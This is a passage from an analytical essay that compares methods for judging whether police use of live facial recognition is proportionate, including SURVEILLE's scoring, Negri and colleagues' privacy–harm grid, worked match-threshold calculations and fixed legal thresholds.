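The EU-funded project SURVEILLE, which began in 2012, adapted Alexy's method to score surveillance technologies. Its leading members included Martin Scheinin, a human rights lawyer, and Tom Sorell, a philosopher. *Matrix of Surveillance Technologies* (Guelke, Sorell and colleagues, 2013) assessed 19 uses of 14 technologies in a fictional serious crime investigation written by the project's police partner. *Consolidated survey of surveillance technologies* (Cayford, van Gulijk and colleagues, 2015) assessed ten more uses in an imaginary city.

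Engineers gave each technology up to ten points for usefulness, which the project called usability.

| Group | A technology earns one point for each of these |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | It produces a useful result; it is simple to operate; evidence shows that its output is accurate |
| Cost | It costs less than €50,000; two people or fewer can run it; it needs no outside staff |
| Privacy by design | It observes objects or data, not people; it records only the target; protections are easy to build in |
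| Excellence | Science and practice have proved its usefulness beyond reasonable doubt |

Lawyers scored the intrusion on each fundamental right separately. They graded both the weight of the right and the depth of the intrusion as 1, 2 or 4 and multiplied the two grades, for a maximum of 16. They then adjusted the score for the reliability of their assessment, leaving it unchanged if solid case law supported the assessment and reducing it by a quarter if the assessment relied on agreement among the project's legal experts. Authorisation by a judge also reduced the score by a quarter. Finally, ethicists marked moral risks, such as errors that lead to an arrest, in green, amber or red.

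The project compared the two scores directly. No intrusion scoring above 10 could be justified, because usefulness scores could not exceed 10. Below that level the comparison was less mechanical, and the researchers judged overall whether to recommend a technology, accept it with qualifications or reject it, according to SURVEILLE's *Final Report Summary*. In the 2013 investigation they found seven uses justified, three suspect, four highly suspect and five impermissible.

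| Use in the 2013 scenario | Usefulness (0–10) | Highest intrusion score (0–16) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open CCTV in a public place | 6 | 2 | Justified |
| Covert photography in a public place | 9 | 8 | Suspect |
| Covert CCTV in a public place | 7 | 8 | Impermissible |
| Microphone hidden in a suspect's home | 8 | 16 | Impermissible |

A warrant could have rescued the covert photography, in the researchers' view, but not the microphone, which would still have scored 12.

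In the 2015 scenario, smart CCTV, which uses software to analyse footage, scored 7 for usefulness and no more than 2 for intrusion. Facewatch, a system for sharing CCTV images between businesses and police, scored 3.5 for usefulness and 8 for intrusion on data protection. The most useful technology was a thermal camera, at 7.5, and the least useful was software for detecting abnormal behaviour, at 2, though both were fairly mild intrusions. Cayford and colleagues concluded that security and privacy do not always trade off against each other. The scores support this, so the suitability and necessity steps should eliminate many bad technologies before the balancing step.

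The scores are much less convincing for close cases, because a high usefulness score does not mean that a device improves security. A device that never detected anything could still score six points, as many as open CCTV, if it was cheap, needed only two operators and recorded only its target. Protecting privacy counts twice, since it raises the usefulness score and lowers the intrusion score. None of the ten points depends on the gravity of the crime, so a van would score the same whether police used it to find a murderer or a shoplifter. The limit of 10 is also arbitrary. If the engineers had scored usefulness out of 20, no intrusion would have been impermissible on that ground.

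The adjustment for reliability is perhaps the oddest feature, because it gives a new technology that no court has considered a lower intrusion score than a familiar one that is just as intrusive. Live facial recognition would have received this lower score until the ruling in Bridges.

SURVEILLE's best idea for facial recognition was to score the intrusion on each person separately. In the imaginary city, ordinary CCTV scored 4 for its intrusion on the privacy of one character, Neil, and 1 for another, Kezia. The van on the shopping street might plausibly score about 5 for usefulness and 2 for an ordinary passer-by's loss of privacy, so it passes. But if officers wrongly stop someone, as they stopped Shaun Thompson, the interference with that person's liberty might score 4 × 2 = 8, and the van fails. At London's 2025 error rate, a van that scans 20,000 people has roughly a one in 15 chance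 of raising a false alert. SURVEILLE has no rule for combining that chance with 20,000 privacy scores of 2.

### A framework that gives no score

*Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023), a report from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, part of Britain's national institute for data science and AI, rejects a single score. It instead lists about fifty questions for officials who run automated analysis on data they have already collected. The framework was not designed for live facial recognition, which collects and analyses data almost simultaneously, but most of the questions still apply.

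| Factor | What the questions cover | Applied to a facial recognition van |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Sensitivity, accuracy, and whether less data would do | The custody photographs and the faces in the street |
| Results | Accuracy, who sees the results, and how the intrusion grows with the number of people | The alerts and what officers do about them |
| Human inspection | When a person checks the output, and whether the workload is manageable | The officer who compares the two images |
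| Tool design | Bias, and how much control users have over thresholds | The match threshold |
| Data management | Access, storage and deletion | Immediate deletion of unmatched templates |
| Timelines and resources | Urgency, the gravity of the harm, and computing power | How soon the suspect might attack again |

The factors affect one another, and Janjeva and colleagues suggest sketching graphs to show how. The less certain an algorithm is, the more results people usually have to check. Officials should demand greater accuracy when they have more time, since an urgent threat may justify a less accurate method. The bends in a curve matter most, because a small change there can make a large difference. Choosing a match threshold, as Essex Police had to, means trading identifications against false alarms along such a curve.

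Each increase in surveillance may also reduce harm by less than the last, until the reduction no longer justifies the extra intrusion. Janjeva and colleagues accept that this point is hard to find and depends on how much privacy the public expects.

Their evidence came from existing research and from interviews and focus groups with 14 people who worked in government and law enforcement or as lawyers outside government. Participants also considered three invented scenarios. Janjeva and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and included few academics or people without experience of this work. It is therefore a poor guide to what the people under surveillance would consider important. Participants rarely or never mentioned how intrusion scales with the number of people affected, although the framework includes a question about it.

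Many participants, especially the lawyers, distrusted numbers because they worried that a formula would give false confidence in difficult middling cases, or miss circumstances that made one case different from another. One pointed out that several techniques used together may reveal more than the sum of what each reveals alone. But another thought that percentages could help officials explain a request to the judges who review it. Janjeva and colleagues settled on structured judgement, which leaves the decision to a person but makes that person address the same factors every time. The answers show where a proposal needs closer scrutiny, and are not meant to add up to a verdict of "proportionate" or "not proportionate".

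Relying on judgement may let assessors' policy preferences affect the result. Janjeva and colleagues themselves cite a study in which legal experts' preferences appeared to influence whether they found an action proportionate. Fifty questions make such preferences easier to spot but cannot remove them. Two officers could give the same answers about the van on the shopping street and still disagree about whether to send it.

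### Guidelines and impact assessments

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU's institutions on privacy, also relies on structured judgement. Its 2019 guidelines on proportionality, written for people who draft EU laws, set out four tasks:

1. Assess how important the aim is and how far the measure would achieve it.
2. Assess the scope and intensity of the interference, including its effect on people who are not the targets.
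3. Decide whether the two are in fair balance.
4. If they are not, look for safeguards that would make the measure proportionate.

The guidelines require evidence at each stage but set no scale for weighing the right against the aim. The Supervisor evidently thinks that safeguards cannot make some measures acceptable. In 2021 it joined the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, in calling for a general ban on using AI to recognise people's features in public places.

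The EU's AI Act requires public bodies to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use high-risk AI systems. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) argues for assessing the effect on the rights themselves, rather than listing the legal duties that apply to a system and checking whether it might breach them. It uses a model from climate science in which the size of a risk depends on the hazard, who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what anyone has done in response. For the van, the hazard might be a biased algorithm. Black Londoners would be more vulnerable to it if officers already stopped them more often, and the check by an officer after each alert would be part of the response.

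The assessor estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm in each scenario, notes which rights the system would promote or demote, and weighs the benefits against the damage. In principle, this is more direct than counting breaches of the rules. But Ferrigno and colleagues treat the weighing as a qualitative judgement and leave a formal model for future work.

They also treat every conclusion as provisional. In their example of facial recognition in public spaces, privacy is the default, public safety can override it, and evidence of discrimination can in turn defeat the case for safety. Essex Police roughly followed this pattern when it suspended its cameras and then resumed using them after a software update.

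### Privacy and security have no common unit

Some legal scholars think that all of these methods rest on a mistake. Stavros Tsakyrakis, in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009), objected that balancing presents moral questions as if they were matters of measurement. Grégoire Webber has pressed a similar objection. Applied to the van, the argument runs as follows:

1. To say that the gain in safety outweighs the loss of privacy, one needs a scale that measures both.
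2. No such scale exists, because a momentary scan and a stab wound are different kinds of harm.
3. So a judge who says that one outweighs the other has decided on some other ground.
4. Talk of weighing hides that ground, and nobody can challenge a reason that the judge has not given.

In a 1988 case, the American judge Antonin Scalia compared this kind of balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

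Alexy replies that judges compare how much each harm matters from the point of view of the constitution, not the harms themselves, and that the grades of light, moderate and serious apply to both. He adds in a later article, *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, that each number stands for a claim, such as "this interference is serious", which someone has to defend with moral argument. This answers the fourth step quite well, because an honest user of the formula has to give reasons. It doesn't fully answer the second. The constitution may be a common point of view, but it doesn't establish that a serious loss of privacy matters exactly as much as a serious loss of safety.

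One could also reply that ranking needs no unit. A judge can rank a stabbing above a scan, just as anyone can tell that a broken leg is worse than a missed bus. Ranking is enough when one side is grave and the other trivial. It is also enough for choosing between two deployments if one intrudes less and is at least as likely to find the suspect.

But a deployment sets 20,000 scans against a small chance of preventing a stabbing. Ranking a stabbing as worse than a scan does not determine how small the chance can be, or how large the crowd. Alexy's formula also needs more than a ranking, because it multiplies values. Suppose privacy is graded moderate for both interference and abstract weight, while safety is graded serious for interference and light for abstract weight. If the facts are equally reliable, his values give 2 × 2 = 4 for privacy and 4 × 1 = 4 for safety, a stalemate. If "serious"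 were worth 3, privacy would outweigh safety by 4 to 3, although the order of the grades would be the same.

A stronger reply is that deciding without a formula still implies an exchange rate between scans and crimes prevented. In the earlier example, a van looking for the stabbing suspect where witnesses had seen him would scan about 5.7 million faces for each stabbing prevented. At a hotspot across London, it would scan about 1.1 billion. A force that approves the first deployment and refuses the second because it scans too many people for too little benefit has implicitly treated preventing one stabbing as worth at least 5.7 million scans but less than 1.1 billion.

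Opponents of balancing can answer that a decision does not always reflect an exchange rate. A force may refuse to scan people outside a mosque because it thinks worshippers have a right to be left alone, not because the number of scans is too high. Decisions can also be inconsistent, in which case they imply no rate at all. Both points are correct, so the argument can't show that an exchange rate is the right one, or that every refusal reflects one.

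Even so, this is the reply that holds up. Refusing to calculate does not avoid the comparison, and calculating lets the public check whether a force treats similar cases alike. If officers approve one deployment at a billion scans per stabbing and reject another at five million, they should be able to point to a difference that explains the two decisions, such as the mosque. Tsakyrakis is still right that choosing the rate is a moral question, which no formula can settle.

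*How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones*, an article named after Scalia's image, points out that the critique of balancing has practical force only if there are other convincing ways to resolve conflicts of values. One option is a fixed rule, such as a list of offences for which the police may scan a crowd. Officers then don't have to weigh privacy against safety at each deployment, but whoever wrote the list had to compare them to decide which offences to leave off. Another option, used in one academic model, is to plot privacy loss and security harm on separate axes, each with its own scale. Someone still has to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable deployments.

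## The two-axis model of privacy loss and security harm

In *Face Recognition*, Negri, Hupont and Gomez (2024) proposed plotting privacy loss against security harm on a grid to decide when the police may use live facial recognition. As far as they know, theirs is the first framework for this decision. Pablo Negri works at the University of Buenos Aires, and Isabelle Hupont and Emilia Gomez work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, although the paper does not state the Commission's official position. SURVEILLE had scored surveillance technologies a decade earlier, but its scores left out the chance that a particular suspect would appear, which matters more than any other number in the two-axis model.

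### The cost/loss rule

The model adapts a rule from weather forecasting, meant for people such as road managers who have to decide whether to salt the roads tonight. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper on the website of Europe's weather forecasting centre, traces the rule to work by Ångström in 1922. Protection costs an amount *C* whether or not the bad weather arrives. Without protection, bad weather causes a loss *L*. If the weather has a probability *q*, the expected loss without protection is *q × L*, so protection is worth buying when *q × L* is more than *C*. In other words:

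*act when the probability of harm > C ÷ L*

Suppose salting costs £2,000 and ice on unsalted roads causes £40,000 of damage. Salting costs 5% as much as the damage, so the council should salt whenever the chance of ice is above 5%. If it salts every time the chance is 10%, it wastes the salt on nine nights out of ten, but ten nights of salt cost £20,000, half the damage from the one icy night.

The calculation is easy because *C* and *L* are both in pounds. Privacy and safety have no common unit, so Negri and colleagues also borrow from medicine, where researchers plot the cost of a treatment against its benefit to health. The slope of a straight line on the graph is the most that a health service will pay for each unit of benefit, and treatments below the line are worth buying. This price connects the two axes, which have different units.

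### The grid and the line

In the facial recognition model, the vertical axis is privacy loss. It depends on density, *d*, which is the number of people per hour who pass the cameras, and on the site cost, *c*, which covers the type of place, the number of cameras and how society views the technology. The horizontal axis is security harm. It depends on *l*, the harm the listed person might cause or suffer, and also on density, presumably because an attacker can hurt more people in a crowd. Negri and colleagues deliberately leave money out of the model.

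They give no formulas for combining these variables, and sort deployments into levels instead.

| Level | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | Open public space, tens to hundreds of people per hour | Streets, squares |
| p2 | Indoor space with restricted entry, hundreds per hour | Airports, stadiums, concerts |
| p3 | Critical infrastructure, hundreds to thousands per hour | Railway stations, shopping malls |
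| h1 | Danger to human life | Murder, kidnapping, missing people |
| h2 | Danger to many lives | Terrorist attacks |

Each pair of levels is a rectangular block on the grid. A street search for a murder suspect, for example, is the block where p1 meets h1. A line then divides the grid into a region where police may deploy, below the line, and a region where they may not, above it:

*s(h) = w × h^r − t*

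- *h* is the security harm.
- *w* is the appearance probability, between 0 and 1.
- *r* is the reliability of the software, also between 0 and 1. Negri and colleagues suggest the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of listed people the system finds.
- *t* is a penalty for duration: 0 for less than a week, 0.25 for a couple of weeks and 0.5 for more than a month.

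With perfect software and a short deployment (*r* = 1, *t* = 0), this is a straight line from the corner of the grid with slope *w*. A deployment lies below the line if its privacy loss is less than *w* times the security harm, or equivalently if *w* is greater than privacy loss divided by security harm. This is the weather rule, with privacy loss in place of the cost of salt and security harm in place of the damage from ice.

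The line often cuts through a block. Negri and colleagues then compare the areas on each side of it. The deployment is proportionate if the part below the line is larger than the part above.

### The minimum appearance probability

Comparing areas on a graph sounds imprecise, but when *r* = 1 and *t* = 0 it amounts to an exact minimum for *w*. The paper does not give the formula, which follows in a few steps:

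1. Let each block have width *W* and height *H*. The centre of the block at harm level *m* and privacy level *n* is at a harm of (*m* − ½)*W* and a privacy loss of (*n* − ½)*H*.
2. A straight line cuts a rectangle into equal halves only if it passes through the centre.
3. If the line passes above the centre, the larger part of the block is below the line, so the police may deploy.
4. At the centre's harm value, the height of the line is *w* × (*m* − ½)*W*. The police may therefore deploy when this is greater than (*n* − ½)*H*.

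Rearranging gives:

*w > (H/W) × (n − ½) ÷ (m − ½)*

The ratio *H/W* is how much privacy loss one step up the grid represents, relative to one step of harm. It does the job of the exchange rate discussed in the previous section. Negri and colleagues use it to represent culture, with 3/13 for a society that tolerates facial recognition, 3/9 for a moderate one and 3/5 for one that guards its privacy. The formula gives these minimum appearance probabilities:

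| Search | Tolerant (3/13) | Moderate (3/9) | Conservative (3/5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, murder suspect (p1, h1) | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Street, terrorist (p1, h2) | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Stadium, murder suspect (p2, h1) | 0.69 | never | never |
| Stadium, terrorist (p2, h2) | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Station, murder suspect (p3, h1) | never | never | never |
| Station, terrorist (p3, h2) | 0.38 | 0.56 | never |

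"Never" means that *w* would have to be at least 1. The table matches the paper's graphs, which use *w* = 0.25 for the tolerant society, 0.5 for the moderate one and 0.75 for the conservative one. In all three societies, the police may search the street for either suspect and the stadium for a terrorist, but not the stadium for a murder suspect or the station for a terrorist. The graphs make the moderate society look stricter than it is, because it would accept a stadium search at a probability of 0.34 as well as at 0.5.

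The row for murder suspects at a station is hard to defend. Even if the police are nearly certain that a killer will pass through a station this afternoon, they may not use the cameras there in any of the three societies. The same is true for a kidnapped child, because missing people and murderers are both at level h1. With such good information, the police could send officers to the platform instead. That may be enough at a small station, but a few officers could easily miss one face among thousands. Whether officers would be enough is also a question of necessity, which the grid does not measure.

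### The London trials

Negri and colleagues try the model on three real cases, starting with two Metropolitan Police trials. In Stratford, east London, on 28 June 2018, the cameras scanned about 10,000 people in six hours against a list of 486 names. The system raised five alerts, and officers spoke to one person and arrested nobody. In Romford, in February 2019, the cameras scanned 10,100 people in six and three-quarter hours against a list of 1,996. The system found 13 matches, leading to three arrests.

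Negri and colleagues class both trials as street deployments (p1), with *w* = 0.3, *r* = 0.85 and *t* = 0. But the police report on the trials did not give the harm levels of the listed people, which is the information a proportionality test most requires. The researchers can therefore conclude only that the deployments were proportionate if the listed people were dangerous enough to reach h1 or h2.

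The inputs they did supply are also doubtful. They call 0.3 a moderate probability, and chose it because the force had picked people from the local area for its list. In Romford the cameras found 13 of 1,996 listed people, or 0.65%. So 0.3 is about 46 times too high if it means the chance that a given listed person would appear, and far too low if it means the chance that at least one would. The result also depends on which social setting is used for London. With perfect software, 0.3 is enough to justify searching a street for a murder suspect in the tolerant setting but not in the moderate one.

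The privacy level may be wrong too. The cameras scanned about 1,700 people an hour in Stratford and 1,500 in Romford, while p1 covers places with tens to hundreds of people. If density decided the level, both trials would belong in p3, where 0.3 is too low for any search in any of the three societies.

Negri and colleagues derived the reliability value of 0.85 from the police's own performance figures. If the four Stratford alerts that led to no conversation were false, only a fifth of the alerts were correct, and the F1 score for that day would have been 0.33 even if the system had missed nobody. Some of the four may have been correct matches whom officers lost in the crowd, but the example shows how much *r* can vary between deployments.

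### The escaped prisoner

The model better suits the search for a 21-year-old soldier, suspected of terrorism and spying, who escaped from Wandsworth prison in London in September 2023. Police recaptured him after four days. Their control room had access to facial recognition, CCTV and phone tracking data, although the technical details of how they used facial recognition are not public. Negri and colleagues assume that the police would put cameras where the public had reported seeing him. They set *w* at 0.75, *r* at 0.9 and *t* at 0, and conclude that the police could search streets, stadiums and stations.

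The police were looking for one man, had a serious reason to find him, and had evidence of where he had been. In that situation, the probability that he would appear has a definite meaning, even if 0.75 is a guess. London's current policy has a separate category for searches like this, which are based on specific intelligence.

The harm level is less clear. The paper assigns him h3 because the charges involved national security, but its table of levels stops at h2, and its final graph places him at h2. In a conservative society, a station search at h2 needs a probability of at least 1, so the police could never deploy, but at h3 the minimum falls to 0.6, and 0.75 would be enough. A spying charge is also weak evidence that a fugitive is likely to kill many people, which is what the top of the harm scale is meant to measure.

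### The Brøndby stadium

Brøndby IF, a Danish football club, installed facial recognition at its stadium in 2019 to keep out fans it had banned for breaking the rules. Denmark's data protection regulator reached its own decision on the system. About 14,000 people attend an average home match, and the list of banned fans holds up to about 100 names. Negri and colleagues place the stadium at p2, with *r* = 0.95 and *t* = 0. They again set *w* at 0.3, but here they call it relatively high because banned fans are likely to try to attend.

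They could not place the deployment on the grid, because the club had banned people for violent behaviour, not for crimes as severe as those in the table. They treat this as a recommendation not to deploy, and suggest considering other measures such as guards or ordinary CCTV.

The paper's answer depends on the crime being missing from a table, which doesn't show that the crime would rank low on the scale. The recommendation might still be right, though readers have to do the calculation themselves to see why. If banned fans counted as h1, level with murderers, the stadium would need an appearance probability of at least 0.69 even in the tolerant society, and 0.3 would fall well short.

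### Adding shoplifting to the scale

The same gap affects most police uses of the cameras. Negri and colleagues state that searching for people who have damaged or stolen property is not proportionate, and they include robbery, although robbers use or threaten force. They don't derive this rule from the model. A legislature could reasonably adopt it, but it would decide a shoplifter's case without using the grid.

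It would exclude much police practice in London. The High Court set out the types of offence that can put someone on the watchlist for a crime hotspot, and they include theft, fraud and property damage as well as terrorism and sexual offences. The man from the earlier example who broke a court order to stay away from his former partner would also be hard to place, because the harm expected from him is assault, and most assaults do not threaten life.

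Suppose a police force tries to fill the gap by adding theft as a new lowest level. Theft becomes h1, murder becomes h2 and terrorism becomes h3. In the moderate society, the minimum probability needed to search a street for a murder suspect falls from 0.33 to 0.11, although neither the suspect nor the street has changed. Searching for a theft suspect now requires 0.33, the same as searching for a murder suspect did before.

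This happens because the blocks are all the same width, so the values come from counting levels. At the centres of the original blocks, a terrorist attack has three times the harm value of a murder, whether it would kill four people or four hundred. Privacy loss rises in the ratio 1 to 3 to 5 from street to stadium to station for the same reason. To avoid this, the model would need harm values that have a meaning outside the grid, such as scores from a crime harm index.

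### Units for time and reliability

The penalty for duration has a fixed size, but the harm axis has no fixed scale. If a force doubles every harm value and every privacy value, the blocks keep their shape and nothing should change. Yet the penalty becomes half as important. The general formula for the minimum, still with perfect software, is:

*w > ((n − ½)H + t) ÷ ((m − ½)W)*

One example is a street search for a murder suspect in the moderate society, where each harm level has a width of either 1 or 9 units.

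| Duration | Minimum *w*, harm levels 1 unit wide | Minimum *w*, harm levels 9 units wide |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a week | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A couple of weeks | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More than a month | never | 0.44 |

On the narrow scale, police could not keep cameras on a street for more than a month to find a murder suspect, however likely he was to appear, while on the wide scale the extra time would hardly matter. An arbitrary choice of units would therefore determine whether fixed cameras like those in Croydon were proportionate.

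Reliability causes a stranger problem: because it is an exponent, the police may do more with worse software when the harm value is between 0 and 1. Suppose *w* is 0.5, and compare perfect software (*r* = 1) with a poor system whose *r* is 0.5. At a harm value of 4, the height of the line is 0.5 × 4 = 2 for the perfect system and 0.5 × √4 = 1 for the poor one, so the police may do less with the worse software, as expected. At a harm value of 0.25, the heights are 0.125 and 0.25, so the police may do more with the worse software, because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a smaller power makes it larger.

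Negri and colleagues seem to have had larger harm values in mind. In one of their examples, lowering *r* from 1 to 0.75 turns a permitted street search into a forbidden one, which is possible only if some harm values in that block are above 1. But they don't rule out a scale from 0 to 1, which would be a natural choice for a police force. Multiplying by *r* instead would fix the problem. The line would become *w × r × h − t*, and a less reliable system would always lower the line.

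### Long watchlists

The paper defines *w* as the probability that "the individual(s) on the watchlist may appear". For the escaped prisoner, this is the probability that one man appears, but the definition is ambiguous when the list is long. London's watchlists averaged 15,537 people, of whom the police identified 0.06% per deployment, according to the equality commission's analysis.

The paper's definition of *w* allows two readings. If *w* is the chance of finding a particular person, it is about 0.0006, far below the lowest figure in the table of minimums, 0.08, so no deployment with such a list would be proportionate. If *w* is the chance of finding at least one person, and the chances are independent, it is 1 − 0.9994^15,537, or about 0.9999, and the police could carry out every search that the grid permits at any value of *w*. A force that wanted to deploy would have a reason to prefer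 the second reading.

A better reading would count only the people at the harm level the police rely on. The chance of finding at least one dangerous person would then depend on how many are on the list. If each has a 0.0006 chance of being found, a street search at level h1 would need about 440 people at that level in the tolerant society, 680 in the moderate one and 1,530 in the conservative one. This reading at least makes the police state how many dangerous people they are looking for. It also stops a long list of petty offenders from raising the probability for everybody else. Environmental protesters not wanted for any crime, whose presence on watchlists drew criticism in 2023 according to the news site Hyphen (2024), would add nothing to the probability.

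It still treats finding one murder suspect and finding five as the same result. Weighting each person's harm by the probability that they appear, then adding up the results, would be more accurate, but the harm values would then have to show how much worse one harm is than another.

### What the grid leaves out

In the weather rule, protection prevents the loss, but an arrest may not prevent any harm. The model includes the probability that a listed person will appear and the reliability of the software, but not the probability that the person will do harm or the chance that the police would soon have found them anyway. These omissions make every deployment look more useful than it is. For the stabbing suspect in the earlier example, including both factors reduces the benefit of catching him to one-fortieth of the benefit of preventing a stabbing.

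The grid also leaves out necessity. Negri and colleagues illustrate four options: doing nothing, sending officers, watching ordinary CCTV and using facial recognition. The grid compares only facial recognition with doing nothing. They bring in the other two options when facial recognition fails the test, as at Brøndby, but the law requires the police to consider milder methods even when facial recognition would pass.

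It is unclear whose attitudes should count in setting the ratio *H/W*. Negri and colleagues acknowledge that no studies yet supply figures for it, and the surveys they cite suggest that attitudes would be hard to reduce to a single number. One survey compared the United States, Britain, Australia and China. Americans trusted the police less than people in Britain and Australia did, but accepted the tracking of citizens more readily. Another survey asked 314 people about 35 uses of facial recognition. They were more comfortable with scanning at a public event if they knew it was for public safety.

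Even a good survey would not show that tolerance makes an intrusion proportionate. If most residents are happy with the cameras, the ratio falls and the police may deploy more often, including against the minority who object and the people the software misidentifies most often. Rights exist partly to protect people from that kind of majority. Data protection decisions might be a better source, since regulators must apply the law, not just report opinion. *Cultured proportionality*, a thesis at the European University Institute, studied 48 opinions and decisions on facial recognition by European and national or regional authorities, along with interviews with 25 current and former members. Its subtitle describes the EU's approach as fragmented, so regulators might not supply a single ratio either.

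### Revisions and alternatives

Negri and colleagues acknowledge several of the model's limits, including its simple straight-line approach and its division of the grid into large blocks. They want citizens and decision-makers to help design a better version, and propose a large survey to find out which deployments people consider proportionate. They have not yet tested whether police or policymakers find the model usable. They do not mention the problems with the exponent, the units or the long watchlist, which a survey would not fix.

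An earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Assessing Proportionate Intervention with Face Recognition Systems*, has the same formula and the same three cases. The revision adds the argument that the model covers most of the main concepts in the EU's AI Act and could support a judge's decision on whether to authorise a deployment. A judge could use the list of variables as a checklist, but relying on the model's verdict would be risky because a change of units can reverse it.

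The later *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead offers five questions, called CRAFT, for deciding on a single deployment. The questions cover who is affected (*community*), which laws apply (*rules*), how people will experience the decision (*affect*), what is known and uncertain (*facts*), and whether the decision-maker has the authority to make it (*title*). Its example is a proposal by an Indian state government to run live facial recognition on railway station cameras.

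On Negri and colleagues' grid, a station is at the highest privacy level, and a search there for a murder suspect would fail the test however likely he was to appear. The CRAFT questions lead to conditions on the Indian deployment rather than a ban. These include a statute that authorises it, an independent audit of accuracy, a way for people to contest matches, and oversight by a judge. Such conditions are more useful to an official who can change the plan. But CRAFT has no procedure for cases in which its questions lead to different answers, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* admits, and hard cases are usually of this kind.

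### The cost/loss rule for single alerts

The weather rule can also help decide how sure the system must be before it raises an alert. Here *C* is the cost of a stop, *L* is the harm that catching the right person would prevent, and the probability is the chance that the alert is correct. Catching someone suspected of a serious crime prevents more harm, so *C ÷ L* is smaller and the police can act on weaker evidence. This is a reason to set a lower match threshold for people suspected of serious crimes than for those suspected of petty ones.

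The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) supplies the numbers for a worked example. During five police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022, 401 volunteers walked past the cameras about ten times each. The laboratory later ran the footage through the software that Essex Police use, searching it against about 180,000 custody photographs. At a match threshold of 63, the software recognised 83% of volunteers whose photographs were on the list and raised no false alerts. At 45, it recognised 94% but raised a false alert for 1.2% of walks by volunteers who were not on the list. For a shorter list, the false alert rate would be proportionally lower.

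Suppose a van scans 20,000 people against a watchlist of 15,000, and each person on the list has a one in 1,000 chance of walking past, roughly the London rate. About 15 listed people will walk past. The table shows what each cut in the match threshold adds.

| Match threshold | Extra listed people recognised | Extra false alerts | Chance that an extra alert is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 63 to 60 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 39% |
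| From 60 to 55 | 0.39 | 2.0 | 16% |
| From 55 to 50 | 0.36 | 5.8 | 6% |
| From 50 to 45 | 0.32 | 11.3 | 3% |
| From 45 to 40 | 0.24 | 28.8 | 0.8% |

Suppose each stop does one unit of harm. If catching a shoplifter is worth four units, an alert must have at least a 25% chance of being correct to justify a stop. That justifies a threshold of 60 but not 55. Catching the stabbing suspect prevents a fortieth of a stabbing on average. If a stabbing is as bad as 2,000 stops, catching him is worth 50 units, and a 2% chance is enough. That justifies a threshold of 45 but not 40. The figure of 2,000 is invented, and a different one would change the result.

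Lowering the match threshold for everyone on the list would produce very many false alerts, but lowering it for a few people has almost no effect on the number, because each name adds only a small share of the risk.

| Match thresholds | False alerts per deployment | Grave suspects recognised | Petty suspects recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 for all 15,000 | 2.8 | 89% | 89% |
| 45 for 50 grave suspects, 60 for the rest | 0.9 | 94% | 87% |
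| 45 for 5,000 grave suspects, 60 for the rest | 7.2 | 94% | 87% |
| 45 for all 15,000 | 20 | 94% | 94% |

With only 50 names at the lower threshold, the van recognises more of the grave suspects and raises about a third as many false alerts as it does with a single threshold of 55. False alerts fall because the threshold is stricter for the other 14,950 names. This reduction disappears if officers put thousands of people in the grave category, which they would have a strong incentive to do.

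The appearance probability matters as much as gravity. If the police have specific intelligence that a man has a 20% chance of passing the van, about 62% of the extra alerts from lowering his threshold from 45 to 40 would be correct. They could then justify a threshold of 40 for him even if he were only a shoplifter.

The chances in the upper rows of the first table are uncertain because they rest on very few events. The laboratory counted 48 false alerts at a threshold of 45, seven at 55 and two at 60. The harm done by a stop is also uncertain. None of London's false matches led to an arrest in the year to September 2025, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. If the officers who check the images dismiss most weak alerts at a glance, a false alert does much less harm than a stop, and the thresholds could be lower still.

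However, a mistaken stop is probably worse for the person stopped when the police think they have found someone violent. Officers may arrive in greater numbers, use handcuffs or be quicker to threaten arrest. If stopping a supposed stabbing suspect does five units of harm instead of one, the required chance rises from 2% to 10%. His match threshold should then be 55, not 45, which removes most of the case for a lower threshold.

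Officers would also have to read the alerts differently. In this example, an alert for a grave suspect at 45 would be correct about 41% of the time, and an alert for a petty suspect at 60 about 94% of the time. An officer who did not know that the more urgent alerts were less reliable might treat a stranger as dangerous because of an alert that is more likely wrong than right.

The extra false alerts would also fall unevenly. At a threshold of 45, with the full list of 180,000 photographs, the National Physical Laboratory found a false alert rate of 5% for Black women, 0.2% for white men and zero for white women. It also found that three volunteers triggered all seven false alerts at a threshold of 55, so a resident who resembles a listed person could be stopped repeatedly.

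National police guidance suggests a false alert rate below one in 1,000 for most deployments, and the laboratory treats a significant difference between groups as unfair if the rate for the worst-affected group exceeds that limit. At a threshold of 45, the rate for Black women would be about one in 72,000 with a watchlist of 50 names, and about one in 700 with 5,000 names, which exceeds the limit. At these rates, police could use this threshold with up to about 3,600 names and stay within the limit.

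## Fixed thresholds: which offences and dangers can justify a deployment

Scoring schemes and grids weigh each deployment separately. A fixed threshold, set in advance by a legislature or court, forbids every deployment that falls below it, even one that the weighing would have allowed. Under the threshold in the EU's AI Act, police may not scan a street for a bicycle thief, even if they expect only ten people to walk past and are sure that the thief will be one of them.

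Even when an offence or danger meets the threshold, the police must still show that the particular deployment is proportionate. The threshold only rules deployments out, including some that a careful judge would have allowed. In return, the public can find out beforehand what the police may do, and an officer can't get a weak case approved by overestimating the chance that the person sought will appear.

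### Gravity, suspicion and imminence

Lawmakers can set a threshold for how serious the offence is, how strong the suspicion against a particular person is, or how soon the harm is likely to happen. For example, they might let police search only for people suspected of offences that carry at least four years in prison, only for people whom officers have reasonable grounds to suspect, or only when an attack is imminent.

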